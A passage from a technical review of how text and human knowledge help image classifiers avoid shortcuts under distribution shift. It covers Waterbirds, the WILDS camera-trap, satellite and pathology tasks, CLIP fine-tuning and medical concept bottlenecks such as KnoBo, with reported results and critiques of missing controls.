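Training without groups favors the background rule. Training with either kind of grouping favors the bird rule despite the grouping errors, but by a much smaller margin. If the bird rule were wrong on 20% of images, equal weighting with grouping errors would favor the background rule, while Clarify, which minimizes the worse group's loss, would still favor the bird rule.

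Real mistakes could be more harmful than random ones because they may follow a pattern. For example, CLIP might put every pond surrounded by trees in the land group. Its accuracy also depends on what it has to recognize. When An and colleagues altered half of their ImageNet photos, CLIP could tell whether a photo had been altered about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Water is probably easier to recognize than some of those changes. But if CLIP put 26% of the waterbird images in the wrong group, weighting the two groups equally would raise the land images' share of the weight from 5% to only about 7%.

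### What the words contribute

In Clarify, the classifier never receives the user's words. The user's phrase matters because it determines the two groups of images the classifier learns from, but a person could produce the same groups by sorting the images by hand. The success of group reweighting shows that a classifier can be taught that the background should not affect its answer without using language.

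Describing a shortcut in text takes much less time than labeling it in every image. Lee, Lam and colleagues cite a study in which people took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully. At that rate, labeling the backgrounds of all 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take about three and a half hours, while participants spent 2.7 minutes on Clarify.

GALS uses human knowledge in a similar way. Given the phrase "a photo of a bird", CLIP produces a rough outline of the bird. A person could draw a better one by hand, but the same phrase works for thousands of images, as long as CLIP can find the bird in them.

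These gains therefore support the value of knowing which cues are relevant more than the value of language itself. A layperson who reads about webbed feet in a class description learns something new about waterbirds, whereas in Clarify the user's phrase only changes how much each training image counts. The classifier still has to learn from the photos what waterbirds look like.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

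The right text is easy to supply for Waterbirds because its shortcut is known in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* criticizes such benchmarks for assuming this knowledge, but recent work often still relies on it. For instance, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) tests prompts with several GPT-4-generated names for each background, such as "forest" and "mountain" for land and "ocean" and "lake" for water. Generating these names still required knowing that the shortcut was the land or water background.

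Lee, Lam and colleagues used Clarify to look for unknown shortcuts in ImageNet. They found 31, including one involving sliding doors, which the model recognized in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. CLIP's similarity scores between images and the researchers' phrases also determined which test images counted as difficult, so part of the gain could reflect how CLIP matches images to a phrase such as "rocky hillside".

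They compared their phrases with those of Bias-to-Text, which finds keywords automatically in captions of misclassified images. Its top keyword for bighorn sheep was "goat", which nearly describes the animal itself. Retraining with its keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the images those keywords singled out, from 45.2% to 44.3%. Human judgment seems to have been useful here, although the researchers who built Clarify chose the phrases themselves.

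In *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025) search the captions of the whole dataset, without needing a trained model's mistakes. Their method collects phrases such as "many kites" and "so many people", groups those with similar meanings, and calculates how strongly each pair of groups is correlated across the images. A person can then remove harmless pairs, such as "teeth" and "smile". For the remaining pairs, the method changes how often it samples each image during training so that, for example, people appear equally often with and without kites.

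Describing the shortcut gave the highest worst-group accuracy on all eight pairs of objects from COCO, beating the best alternative that used neither text nor group labels by 0.4 to 3.7 points. For recognizing televisions, which often appear with chairs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 84.2%. The best alternative reached 82.1%, so most of that improvement was possible without text.

The captions did not have to be complete. Across 20 features, the correlation between what the captions mentioned and what the labels recorded was only 0.55, but captions and labels agreed better on which features tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.78. Still, captions can't reveal a shortcut that none of them mentions, such as a hospital's metal token on an X-ray when the report describes only the lungs.

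Even a complete list of shortcuts would be hard to use, because each added shortcut multiplies the number of groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) gives the number of groups as the number of classes times the number of values of each shortcut. Two classes and one two-valued shortcut make four groups, as in Waterbirds. Ten such shortcuts would make 2,048 groups, and a training set the size of Waterbirds would average only about two images per group.

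## Wildlife, satellite and tissue images: the WILDS evidence, from 2020

Waterbirds has a single, obvious shortcut. When ecologists put a camera in a new place, the light, plants, camera angle and mix of animals all change at once, and it is hard to know in advance which of these a model relies on. *WILDS* (2020), led by Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa, brought together ten datasets with natural shifts of this kind. Koh had previously led the work on concept bottlenecks, and Sagawa had led the work on Waterbirds.

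Researchers have tried text on three of the image tasks:

- iWildCam has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when they detect heat or movement. A model has to recognize 182 animal species in photos from cameras that are missing from its training data.
- FMoW (Functional Map of the World) has 523,846 satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. A model trains on images from before 2013 and has to classify images from 2016 or later.
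- Camelyon17 has 455,954 small squares from microscope images of lymph nodes, which come from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. A model has to detect tumor tissue at a hospital that is missing from its training data.

Each task has its own measure. Camelyon17 uses ordinary accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. FMoW uses accuracy in the region where the model does worst. iWildCam uses *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Suppose a camera takes 990 photos of zebras and 10 of leopards. A model that always answers "zebra" has an accuracy of 99%, but its F1 is 0.995 for zebras and 0 for leopards, so its macro F1 is about 0.50, or 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

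These were the original results for standard image networks, which used no text:

| Task | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |

The FMoW comparison isolates the effect of the shift best, because both networks were tested on images from the later period, and the one with the higher score had trained partly on images from that period. For the other two tasks, the columns come from different images, so those from the new cameras or the new hospital might be harder to classify even for a network trained on them. The Camelyon17 results also vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points under the shift.

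Reducing the loss on the worst group had worked well on Waterbirds, but here it did worse than ordinary training, scoring 23.9 on iWildCam, 30.8% on FMoW and 68.4% on Camelyon17. A model can perform equally well on all the hospitals in its training data and still fail at a new one.

### CLIP on specialized images

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports results on two of these tasks for a mid-sized CLIP model given only the class names. Its macro F1 on iWildCam's new cameras was 11.0, and its worst-region accuracy on FMoW was 18.7%. It averaged 58.7% on five shifted versions of ImageNet. On PatchCamelyon, another set of tissue images with two classes, it scored 56.5%, not much better than guessing.

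CLIP scored 8.7 on iWildCam's old cameras and slightly better on the new ones. It had trained on neither group, so both were equally new to it and the difference is not evidence of robustness. CLIP's robustness on ImageNet's variants came mainly from its varied training images, but web photos probably include few night shots of animals from motion-triggered cameras and even fewer images of lymph node tissue.

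A different pretrained model can give very different results. BioMedCLIP learned from 15 million pairs of biomedical images and text. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) tested it on Camelyon17 without further training. It scored 77.7% on the original hospitals and 84.6% on the new one. This suggests that the new hospital's images are not inherently harder, so the 23-point drop in the original experiment probably came from the shift.

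### Fine-tuning with class names

Most users who have labeled images would *fine-tune* CLIP, which means training it further on their own task. The usual way is to replace the text with an ordinary classification layer and train the image encoder. Goyal and colleagues instead kept the text. Their method, FLYP (short for "finetune like you pretrain"), turns each label into a sentence such as "a photo of a zebra" and continues CLIP's original training on these image-text pairs. For image i in a batch, the loss is:

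−log [ exp(f_i · g_i) / Σ_j exp(f_i · g_j) ]

Here f_i is the vector for the image, g_i is the vector for its own sentence, and the sum runs over all the sentences in the batch. A second term does the same for each sentence, summing over all the images. Training updates both encoders, and the finished model classifies images the same way as zero-shot CLIP.

| Training of the same CLIP model | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, earlier period | FMoW, later period, worst region |
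|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| Final layer only | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5% | 39.2% |
| Final layer first, then the whole network | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4% | 40.4% |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6% | 41.3% |

On iWildCam, FLYP beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.1 points on the known cameras but by only 0.6 on the new ones, where the 95% confidence interval around FLYP's score was ±1.2. On FMoW under the shift, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.1 points and the best alternative in the table by 0.9.

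The comparison varies the loss and whether the text encoder is also trained, but not the words, since ordinary fine-tuning also started from CLIP's vectors for the class names. When Goyal and colleagues used FLYP's sentences and trained both encoders, but with the usual classification loss, the iWildCam scores fell by 2 points on known cameras and 0.6 on new ones. Freezing the text encoder lowered the scores by 2.5 and 1.3 points. On ImageNet, one sentence per class worked as well as 80. The team concluded that the benefit comes from matching the original training as closely as possible.

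The experiments did not test the effect of adding descriptions of the animals or giving the classes the wrong names. With so many labeled training photos, the text encoder might learn "class 17" almost as well as "zebra", so the results are weak evidence of what the names contribute.

A larger CLIP model with FLYP then set a record on iWildCam, as of December 2022. To get this score, Goyal and colleagues also averaged the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original CLIP. The earlier records make a useful comparison:

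| Model | Known cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L, average of over 70 fine-tuned models | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| ViT-L with FLYP | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

ResNet-50 and PNASNet are image networks without a text encoder. A straight line through their two results predicts a macro F1 of about 45.9 on new cameras for a model that scores 59.9 on known ones, and FLYP got 46.0. Two points make a weak baseline, but the gap between known and new cameras hardly changed from the worst model to the best. Macro F1 on new cameras rose by 13 points because the models became better at recognizing animals anywhere, and the results show no sign that text added effective robustness.

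### Describing the animals

Fabian, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images*, did change the text. Their test photos, from the Magdalena Medio region of Colombia, were still unpublished, so the models could not have seen them. The models had to choose among 20 genera, or groups of closely related species. GPT-4 condensed Wikipedia articles into descriptions of what a photo could show, leaving out facts such as weight and smell.

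A large CLIP model classified 35.9% of the photos correctly with the genus names and 44.3% with the descriptions. The model and the photos stayed the same, so the gain came from the text. But the baseline may have been weak, because genus names are in Latin and CLIP had also done very badly with scientific names in Pham and colleagues' bird experiment. When every genus counted equally, accuracy rose less, from 33.1% to 36.2%. Fabian and colleagues did not try swapped descriptions or random text.

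In the full method, WildMatch, the multimodal language model LLaVA writes a description of the animal in the photo, and GPT-4 picks the genus whose description fits best. WildMatch does this for five separately generated descriptions and takes a majority vote. It does not use CLIP's similarity scores for the final answer. GPT-4 receives information about the photo only as text, which makes WildMatch a kind of concept bottleneck with sentences in place of scores.

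LLaVA's initial captions included speculation about new species and made-up colors for animals in black-and-white night photos. Fabian and colleagues removed color words from the captions of black-and-white photos, added expert terms from Wikipedia for visible body parts, and trained LLaVA on the improved captions. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 70.1%, and combining the votes from several photos of the same visit raised it to 77.5%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 93.9%, but it had been trained on more than 33,000 labeled photos from the same collection.

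One of their experiments changed only the training captions. LLaVA learned from the same set of about 1,500 photos with either automatic captions or captions based on people's judgments of which features were visible. Accuracy on the Colombian photos was 57.2% with the automatic captions and 62.0% with the captions based on people's judgments. Captions that match the photo evidently help, but they describe individual photos, and the experiment did not vary the class descriptions that GPT-4 used. GPT-4 also saw the name of each genus next to its description, so it may have used what it already knew about the animals. Swapping the descriptions between genera would test this.

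*CATALOG* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2024) includes a cleaner test of class descriptions, which kept CLIP fixed and changed only its text. The test used Terra Incognita, a collection of camera-trap photos from the American Southwest with 16 classes. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and the researchers wrote templates that describe the kind of picture, such as "a photo captured by a camera trap of a …". They then averaged the vectors of all the sentences for each class.

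| Text for each class | First group of locations | Second group of locations | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a …" | 39.1% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Species descriptions | 37.9% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| Camera-trap templates | 44.3% | 33.7% | 38.3% |
| Both | 44.4% | 34.7% | 38.9% |

The last column weights the two groups by their number of photos. Descriptions added 0.4 points on their own and 0.6 on top of the templates, while the templates alone added 1.7. Text about the camera therefore helped more than text about the animal. Roth and colleagues found, using random words, that averaging over several sentences can also raise accuracy by itself. Santamaria and colleagues did not control for this.

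One of the two groups of locations was meant to resemble Terra Incognita's training photos and the other to differ from them. CLIP had trained on neither group, so comparing them does not measure a distribution shift in this experiment. The researchers also cropped the photos to the animals, which removed much of the background and with it the most obvious shortcuts.

Other tests on Terra Incognita changed the model as well as the text. In *WildCLIP*, Gabeff, Russwurm and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on photos from Snapshot Serengeti, a Tanzanian camera-trap project, so that users could search for animals and scenes in plain language. In Santamaria and colleagues' tests, WildCLIP scored 40.4% and 38.9% on the two groups. Their full model was also trained on Serengeti photos, and it adds a comparison between LLaVA's description of the photo and the class text. It scored 48.6% and 41.9%.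 BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 10 million images from across the tree of life, scored 21.1% and 14.5%. WildCLIP and the full model were trained on many more camera-trap photos than plain CLIP, which could explain their lead even if better text contributed nothing.

When the models trained on Terra Incognita itself, the two groups did measure the effect of new locations:

| Model | Familiar locations | New locations | Drop |
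|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image encoder with ordinary labels | 77.6% | 71.9% | 5.7 |
| WildCLIP | 91.7% | 84.5% | 7.2 |
| Santamaria and colleagues' model | 89.6% | 84.3% | 5.3 |

The models that kept the text were much more accurate in both places, but they lost about as much as the model without it.

### Describing the places

Instead of describing the animals, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, used text to create more varied training photos. Lisa Dunlap had also led the work on LADS, which moves image vectors toward a described background. The new method, ALIA, changes the pictures themselves:

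1. A captioning model describes the photos, and GPT-4 condenses the captions into fewer than ten settings that could apply to any class, such as "near a large body of water in the middle of a field".
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, edits the training photos to match these settings.
3. CLIP removes edits that no longer show the right kind of object. A classifier trained on the original photos then removes edits that changed too little or made the animal look like another species.

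The researchers tested ALIA on a small part of iWildCam, with seven classes and two new locations. They added the same number of images in each case:

| Images added to the training set | Accuracy at new locations |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| New images generated from text alone | 75.6% |
| Patches cut and pasted between training photos | 77.6% |
| ALIA's edited photos | 84.9% |
| Real photos from other new locations | 74.1% |

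Surprisingly, edited photos helped more than real ones. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this partly to where the descriptions came from. For this task, they captioned empty photos from the test locations, so the text included information about the places where they tested the model. Cutting and pasting patches, which involves no text, achieved 10 of ALIA's 17 points. More than half of the test photos show impalas, so always answering "impala" would score about 54%.

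They also compared ALIA's descriptions with a single general prompt, "a camera trap photo of a … in the wild". The photos, the editor and the classifier stayed the same, and these results are from before the filtering step:

| Text for the image editor | iWildCam subset | CUB | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general prompt | 79.9% ± 4.2 | 71.0% ± 0.5 | 63.6% ± 1.4 |
| ALIA's descriptions of settings | 82.6% ± 2.2 | 71.3% ± 0.9 | 70.2% ± 0.5 |

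CUB and Waterbirds had similar general prompts. On the iWildCam subset, editing with the general prompt raised accuracy by 12 points, and better descriptions added another 2.7, which is within the uncertainty. Switching to another image editor with nearly the same descriptions lowered accuracy to 76.2%, so the choice of editor seems to have mattered more than the wording.

Waterbirds is the exception, with a clear gain of 6.6 points. In this version of the dataset, every training photo shows a bird on its usual background. A prompt such as "in a bamboo forest" can put waterbirds on land, while "in nature" may not change the background. Naming the setting helps when it adds a combination that the training photos lack.

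ALIA chooses its descriptions without checking which images the classifier gets wrong. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the classifier's errors to guide image generation and reports better results than ALIA while using less data.

### Concept bottlenecks at a new hospital

Choi and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on five datasets, of which only Camelyon17 belongs to WILDS. The others were Waterbirds, MetaShift and two sets of small photos with added noise and blur. Their method, CONDA, uses unlabeled images to adapt a trained bottleneck to new conditions. It first changes the concept vectors so that the scores on the new images resemble those from training. It then retrains the final layer and adds a few new concepts.

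Retraining needs labels, so CONDA makes its own. For each new image, it takes the answer of either zero-shot classification or a linear probe, whichever is more confident. These are the results on Camelyon17, where all the models use BioMedCLIP's image features:

| Model | Original hospitals | New hospital | New hospital, with CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 77.7% | 84.6% | – |
| Linear probe | 92.1% | 93.7% | – |
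| Post-hoc CBM | 89.1% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 94.2% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Bottleneck with learned, unnamed concepts | 97.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

The linear probe lost no accuracy at the new hospital, whereas the original WILDS network had lost 23 points. Nearly all of this improvement came from the pretrained model. The two bottlenecks with concepts from text did slightly worse at the new hospital than the probe, which has no concepts. The best model learned unnamed concepts during training and scored 95.0% at the new hospital, the highest in this study. These results give no reason to think that naming concepts helps a model stay accurate at a new hospital.

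CONDA raised the accuracy of both text-based bottlenecks by about 1.5 points but lowered that of the best model by 2.5. This makes sense if the adapted models learn to imitate the source of their labels. The best model was already more accurate than the linear probe, so it had little to gain from imitating the probe.

The same thing seems to have happened on Waterbirds. After the backgrounds changed, Post-hoc CBM's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 32.0%, worse than guessing, because its concepts described backgrounds rather than birds. CONDA raised it to 60.7%, almost matching zero-shot CLIP's 61.1%. Encouragingly, some of the added concepts matched the words "feathers", "wings" and "beak". But the adapted model also began to count land concepts as evidence for "waterbird". It had learned the new link between birds and backgrounds in the test images, another shortcut that would fail if the backgrounds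 changed again.

### Which shifts a class description could help with

None of these studies changed only the class descriptions while keeping the model and images fixed on iWildCam, FMoW or Camelyon17. The closest are the CLIP experiments on photos from Colombia and the American Southwest, where descriptions added 8.4 points over Latin names and 0.4 points over a simple prompt. Neither experiment measured whether descriptions reduce the drop in performance at a new location. The effect of descriptions may well differ between the three tasks.

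Animals are the most promising case for class descriptions. A zebra has stripes wherever it is photographed, so a description of its body stays accurate when the background changes. Descriptions could help most with rare species, which have few training photos but count as much as common ones in macro F1. But camera traps often capture only a leg or a blurred shape, and the colors in a description don't help at night.

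Land use is harder to describe because people define many classes by what happens in a place. From above, a hospital and a shopping mall can both look like large buildings with parking lots. The same kind of place may also look different in another part of the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model correctly classified 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. A description based on American shopping malls might widen that gap, and a better one would require someone who knows what malls look like in each region.

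The main difference between hospitals in Camelyon17 is probably how they stain the tissue, judging by earlier research that Koh and colleagues cite. A description of a tumor might mention the size and shape of its cells, but the stain changes the color of both healthy and diseased tissue and doesn't define a tumor. The description could at most direct the model to the cells' shape, if the model can recognize it. A person would have to describe the shift between hospitals instead of the class to tell the model that color doesn't matter, and training on slides with many different stains could teach it the same thing without words.

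## Medical knowledge as a bottleneck, from 2024

In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to give image models a start like that of medical students, who read about what a disease looks like before they see many patients. Their model, KnoBo (short for "knowledge-enhanced bottleneck"), takes its concepts from medical literature. Yue Yang also led the work on LaBo, an earlier bottleneck with concepts from text.

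Yang and colleagues first tested whether a vision network's design gives it a useful starting point before any training. They passed images through a network with random weights and trained a linear classifier on the output. On everyday photos, this averaged 30.7% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for a classifier that used raw pixels. On chest X-rays, the untrained network did worse than raw pixels (50.6% versus 53.2%), and on images of skin lesions the two were about equal. They concluded that vision networks lack a suitable prior for medical images and tried to supply one in words. The experiment is weak evidence about trained networks, though, and all the models they later compared had already learned from medical images.

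### From journal articles to a diagnosis

KnoBo aims for a high value of this sum:

log P(C) + log P(θ) + log P(y | I, C, θ)

C is the list of concepts, θ the weights that connect concepts to diagnoses, I an image and y its diagnosis. As in imitative generalization, the first terms reward what is plausible before anyone looks at the training data. Here, however, a language model decides what is plausible. KnoBo has three parts:

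1. *Concepts.* For each diagnosis, a search finds ten relevant passages in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions about the image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). Each question then becomes a new search query. The process stops at about 200 questions, and KnoBo keeps the 150 that its classifiers can answer most accurately.
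2. *Concept classifiers.* For each question, another language model reads 2,000 X-ray reports and decides whether each report implies a "yes". A simple classifier then learns to predict those answers from the X-rays.
3. *Diagnosis.* A linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the 150 concept probabilities. An additional loss pushes each weight toward the sign that a language model expects.

With N classes and N_C concepts, the additional loss is:

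L_prior = (1 / (N · N_C)) Σ |tanh(w) − w_prior|

The sum runs over all the weights w. The target w_prior is +1 if the concept should count in favor of the diagnosis and −1 if it should count against it, and tanh maps each weight to between −1 and 1. If the target is +1, a weight of 2 adds only 0.04 to the sum, while a weight of −2 adds 1.96. A shortcut in the training images can still reverse a weight, but only if the reversal improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

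Skin images do not come with such reports, so GPT-4V wrote descriptions for 56,590 of them. The skin concepts therefore depend on what a general-purpose model could recognize in the images.

### Ten shortcuts that reverse

Yang and colleagues built ten tasks, each with two classes and a planted shortcut. In the X-ray task based on sex, for example, all the training images for one diagnosis come from men and all those for the other come from women. The test images reverse this. As in TravelingBirds, a model that relied only on the shortcut would get every test image wrong. Both classes are equally common, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

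These are the average results for five X-ray tasks and five skin tasks, with the training pattern (ID) and after the reversal (OOD):

| Model | X-ray, ID | X-ray, OOD | Skin, ID | Skin, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer (ViT) | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 89.9% | 51.4% |
| Language-shaped learning | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
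| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

KnoBo beat the linear probe by 28.1 points on the reversed X-ray tasks and 18.4 points on the reversed skin tasks. These are large gains, but the X-ray average is only 8.8 points above guessing. The results for the individual tasks vary widely:

| Shortcut | Linear probe, OOD | Language-shaped learning, OOD | KnoBo, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 46.7% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
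| X-ray: age | 11.4% | 53.8% | 38.8% |
| X-ray: standing or lying down | 17.0% | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| X-ray: race | 71.4% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| X-ray: source dataset | 6.8% | 31.8% | 52.3% |
| Skin: sex | 69.7% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Skin: age | 60.7% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: head or limbs | 37.2% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Skin: skin color | 65.8% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Skin: hospital | 27.1% | 27.9% | 77.5% |

On the X-ray age task, KnoBo was right only 38.8% of the time, so it still relied on the patient's age more than on the disease. It also relied too much on the patient's position, but to a lesser extent. When the shortcut was the source dataset, KnoBo did little better than guessing, though the linear probe was wrong on almost every image. When the shortcut was sex or race, KnoBo recognized the disease well despite the reversal.

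On skin images, much of KnoBo's lead over language-shaped learning comes from one task. KnoBo was almost 50 points ahead when the shortcut was the hospital, but averaged only 3.6 points ahead on the other four tasks. The published average of 70.5% seems slightly too low, since the five individual results average 71.9%.

The shortcut inflates the other models' scores on images with the training pattern, so KnoBo's lower accuracy there is not necessarily a loss. Ten further datasets without a planted shortcut give a better idea of how much accuracy KnoBo loses. On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo scored 73.1%, close to the linear probe's 73.8% and above the fine-tuned network's 70.2%. On ordinary skin images, it scored 78.1%, compared with 82.8% for the linear probe and 84.3% for the fine-tuned network. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on skin images to the smaller and less reliable set of skin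 descriptions.

### What the concepts contributed

Language-shaped learning is the most informative comparison. Yang and colleagues' version trained the image network on the same concept labels as KnoBo, then fitted an ordinary linear classifier to its features. It has no bottleneck and no expected signs, yet on X-rays it gained 24.4 points over the linear probe, compared with KnoBo's 28.1, and it did 15 points better on the age task. On skin images, it gained only 7.0 points, compared with KnoBo's 18.4. KnoBo also kept more of its accuracy on ordinary X-rays, where language-shaped learning scored only 67.0%.

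Most of the X-ray gain therefore did not require a bottleneck. It may have come from the concept labels, up to 2,000 for each of 150 concepts, which describe images without the planted shortcut. Some labels also nearly give the diagnosis. In three of the X-ray tasks, the model must tell atelectasis, a collapse of part or all of a lung, from fluid around the lung. GPT-4 was told not to name the disease in its questions, but one of them was "Is there lung collapse?" A classifier for that concept is nearly an atelectasis detector trained on other patients. Training an ordinary classifier on the diagnoses in the same reports would show how much the other concepts add, but Yang and colleagues did not do this.

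They did remove parts of KnoBo. The last row of this table is a version of Post-hoc CBM that receives the same PubMed concepts, scored by CLIP, but can also use the image features directly:

| Version | X-ray, OOD | Skin, OOD | Ordinary X-rays | Ordinary skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KnoBo | 58.8% | 70.5% | 73.1% | 78.1% |
| CLIP similarities as concept scores | 51.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
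| No loss for expected signs | 48.1% | 69.1% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| Same concepts, with a way around them | 30.6% | 52.0% | 74.7% | 81.7% |

Replacing the trained concept classifiers with CLIP similarities lowered the score on the reversed X-rays by 7.3 points, about a quarter of the gain over the linear probe. Yang and colleagues had trained this CLIP model on medical images, and general models may do worse. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) found that zero-shot concept scores were poor on medical images, and that information about which concepts go with which class raised concept accuracy by more than 30%.

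The last row shows that good concepts do not help if the model can bypass them. Post-hoc CBM, which has direct access to the image features, did no better on the reversed tasks than the linear probe.

Removing the loss for expected signs reduced performance on the reversed X-rays even more, by 10.7 points. This loss uses meaning most directly, since the language model must correctly identify which findings support which diagnosis. But it also limits how much the final layer can learn from the misleading training images. Repeating the experiment with random signs would separate the two effects. Giving each concept a single sign is also a simplification. In a model described in *SkinCon* (2023), a scar counted as evidence that a lesion was benign, but skin cancers can also return near the scar from an earlier removal.

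Drawing the concepts from medical documents made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over images with the training pattern and images with the pattern reversed, KnoBo scored 74.3% on X-rays with concepts from PubMed and 72.9% when GPT-4 wrote the concepts without any documents. On skin images, it scored 78.3% with PubMed and 78.4% without documents. Concepts from medical textbooks did slightly worse than GPT-4's own on both image types. GPT-4 had probably learned much of this material already. The documents still let a doctor check where a concept came from.

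None of KnoBo's published tests uses meaningless or irrelevant concepts as a control. One experiment varied the number of "randomly selected concepts", but these all came from the real ones. The control matters because a classifier can be accurate even when its concepts are irrelevant, as Tapli and colleagues' was with Roman law terms. A control for KnoBo could use questions that the reports can answer but that are unrelated to the diagnosis.

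Some of the concepts could even have referred directly to a shortcut. Two medical students reviewed 300 concepts from different versions of KnoBo and marked some as irrelevant, including "Are skin lesions involving the face and scalp?" In the task that compares lesions on the head and limbs, the lesion's location is the shortcut.

### An earlier X-ray bottleneck

A simpler bottleneck had already reduced reliance on shortcuts without training any concept classifiers. In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for visual signs of each disease. They then used BioViL, a vision-language model for medical images, to score each X-ray for each sign by averaging the similarity between the sign's text and each region of the image. A linear classifier learned to predict the diagnosis from these scores.

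They tested it on tasks with reversed sex and age patterns. These are the accuracies after the reversal, with BioViL's image features in every model:

| Model | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 71.6% | 9.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 77.4% | 13.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| Yan and colleagues' bottleneck | 79.6% | 50.7% |

On the age task, the bottleneck raised accuracy by 41 points, but only to the level of guessing. Its predictions no longer followed age most of the time, but this accuracy doesn't show that it could tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Differences between the three bottlenecks also suggest that how a model computes and uses concept scores matters a great deal. The age result is not directly comparable with KnoBo's 38.8%, because Yan and colleagues compared patients aged 16 or under with those aged 70 or over, while Yang and colleagues used cutoffs of 30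 and 60.

### Telling a model which concepts matter

Medical knowledge can also help after someone has chosen the concepts. Pang, Ke and colleagues asked a pathologist to rank 11 concepts by their importance for recognizing each of five types of white blood cell (*Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2024). For eosinophils, for example, the color of the granules is very important, while the shape of the cell is not.

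During training, their method removes one concept at a time and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. An additional loss rewards large changes for concepts the pathologist ranked high and small changes for those she ranked low. The researchers then tested the model on two datasets with different stains and imaging devices.

Unlike Yang and colleagues, they included a control with random knowledge. These are the macro F1 scores:

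| Importance of concepts | First new dataset (Scirep) | Second new dataset (RaabinWBC) |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Random | 67.4 | 52.7 |
| Pathologist's ranking | 70.5 | 58.4 |

The pathologist's ranking scored 3.1 and 5.7 points higher than the random control. This is evidence that correct knowledge helps, although the 95% confidence intervals are as wide as ±5.6 points. Clinical knowledge also raised F1 on an unfamiliar set of skin images by 1.3 to 4.4 points, depending on the model.

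Later tests did not reproduce the benefit consistently. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, implemented the same loss with two image networks and reported these accuracies on new datasets:

| New dataset and network | Plain bottleneck | With clinical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, VGG16 | 65.7% | 62.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-34 | 62.9% | 62.3% |
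| Scirep blood cells, VGG16 | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Scirep blood cells, ResNet-34 | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| RaabinWBC blood cells, VGG16 | 75.1% | 77.2% |
| RaabinWBC blood cells, ResNet-34 | 37.4% | 16.7% |

Clinical knowledge helped in two of the six comparisons and made results much worse in one. He and colleagues report no uncertainties, and Pang and colleagues had not used ResNet-34, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. But the failure suggests that knowing a concept is important does not help if the model can no longer recognize it, or if a new stain has made the description wrong. The cell fluid, for example, looks mostly blue in the training images and pink in RaabinWBC.

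The remedy from He and colleagues uses a few labeled images from the new setting to find concepts whose scores have changed. It switches off the misleading ones and doubles useful ones that have become too weak. With four images per class, this raised ResNet-34's accuracy on RaabinWBC from 37.4% to 55.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reached 75.7%, but it reduced accuracy on the original dataset from 99.8% to 63.0%.

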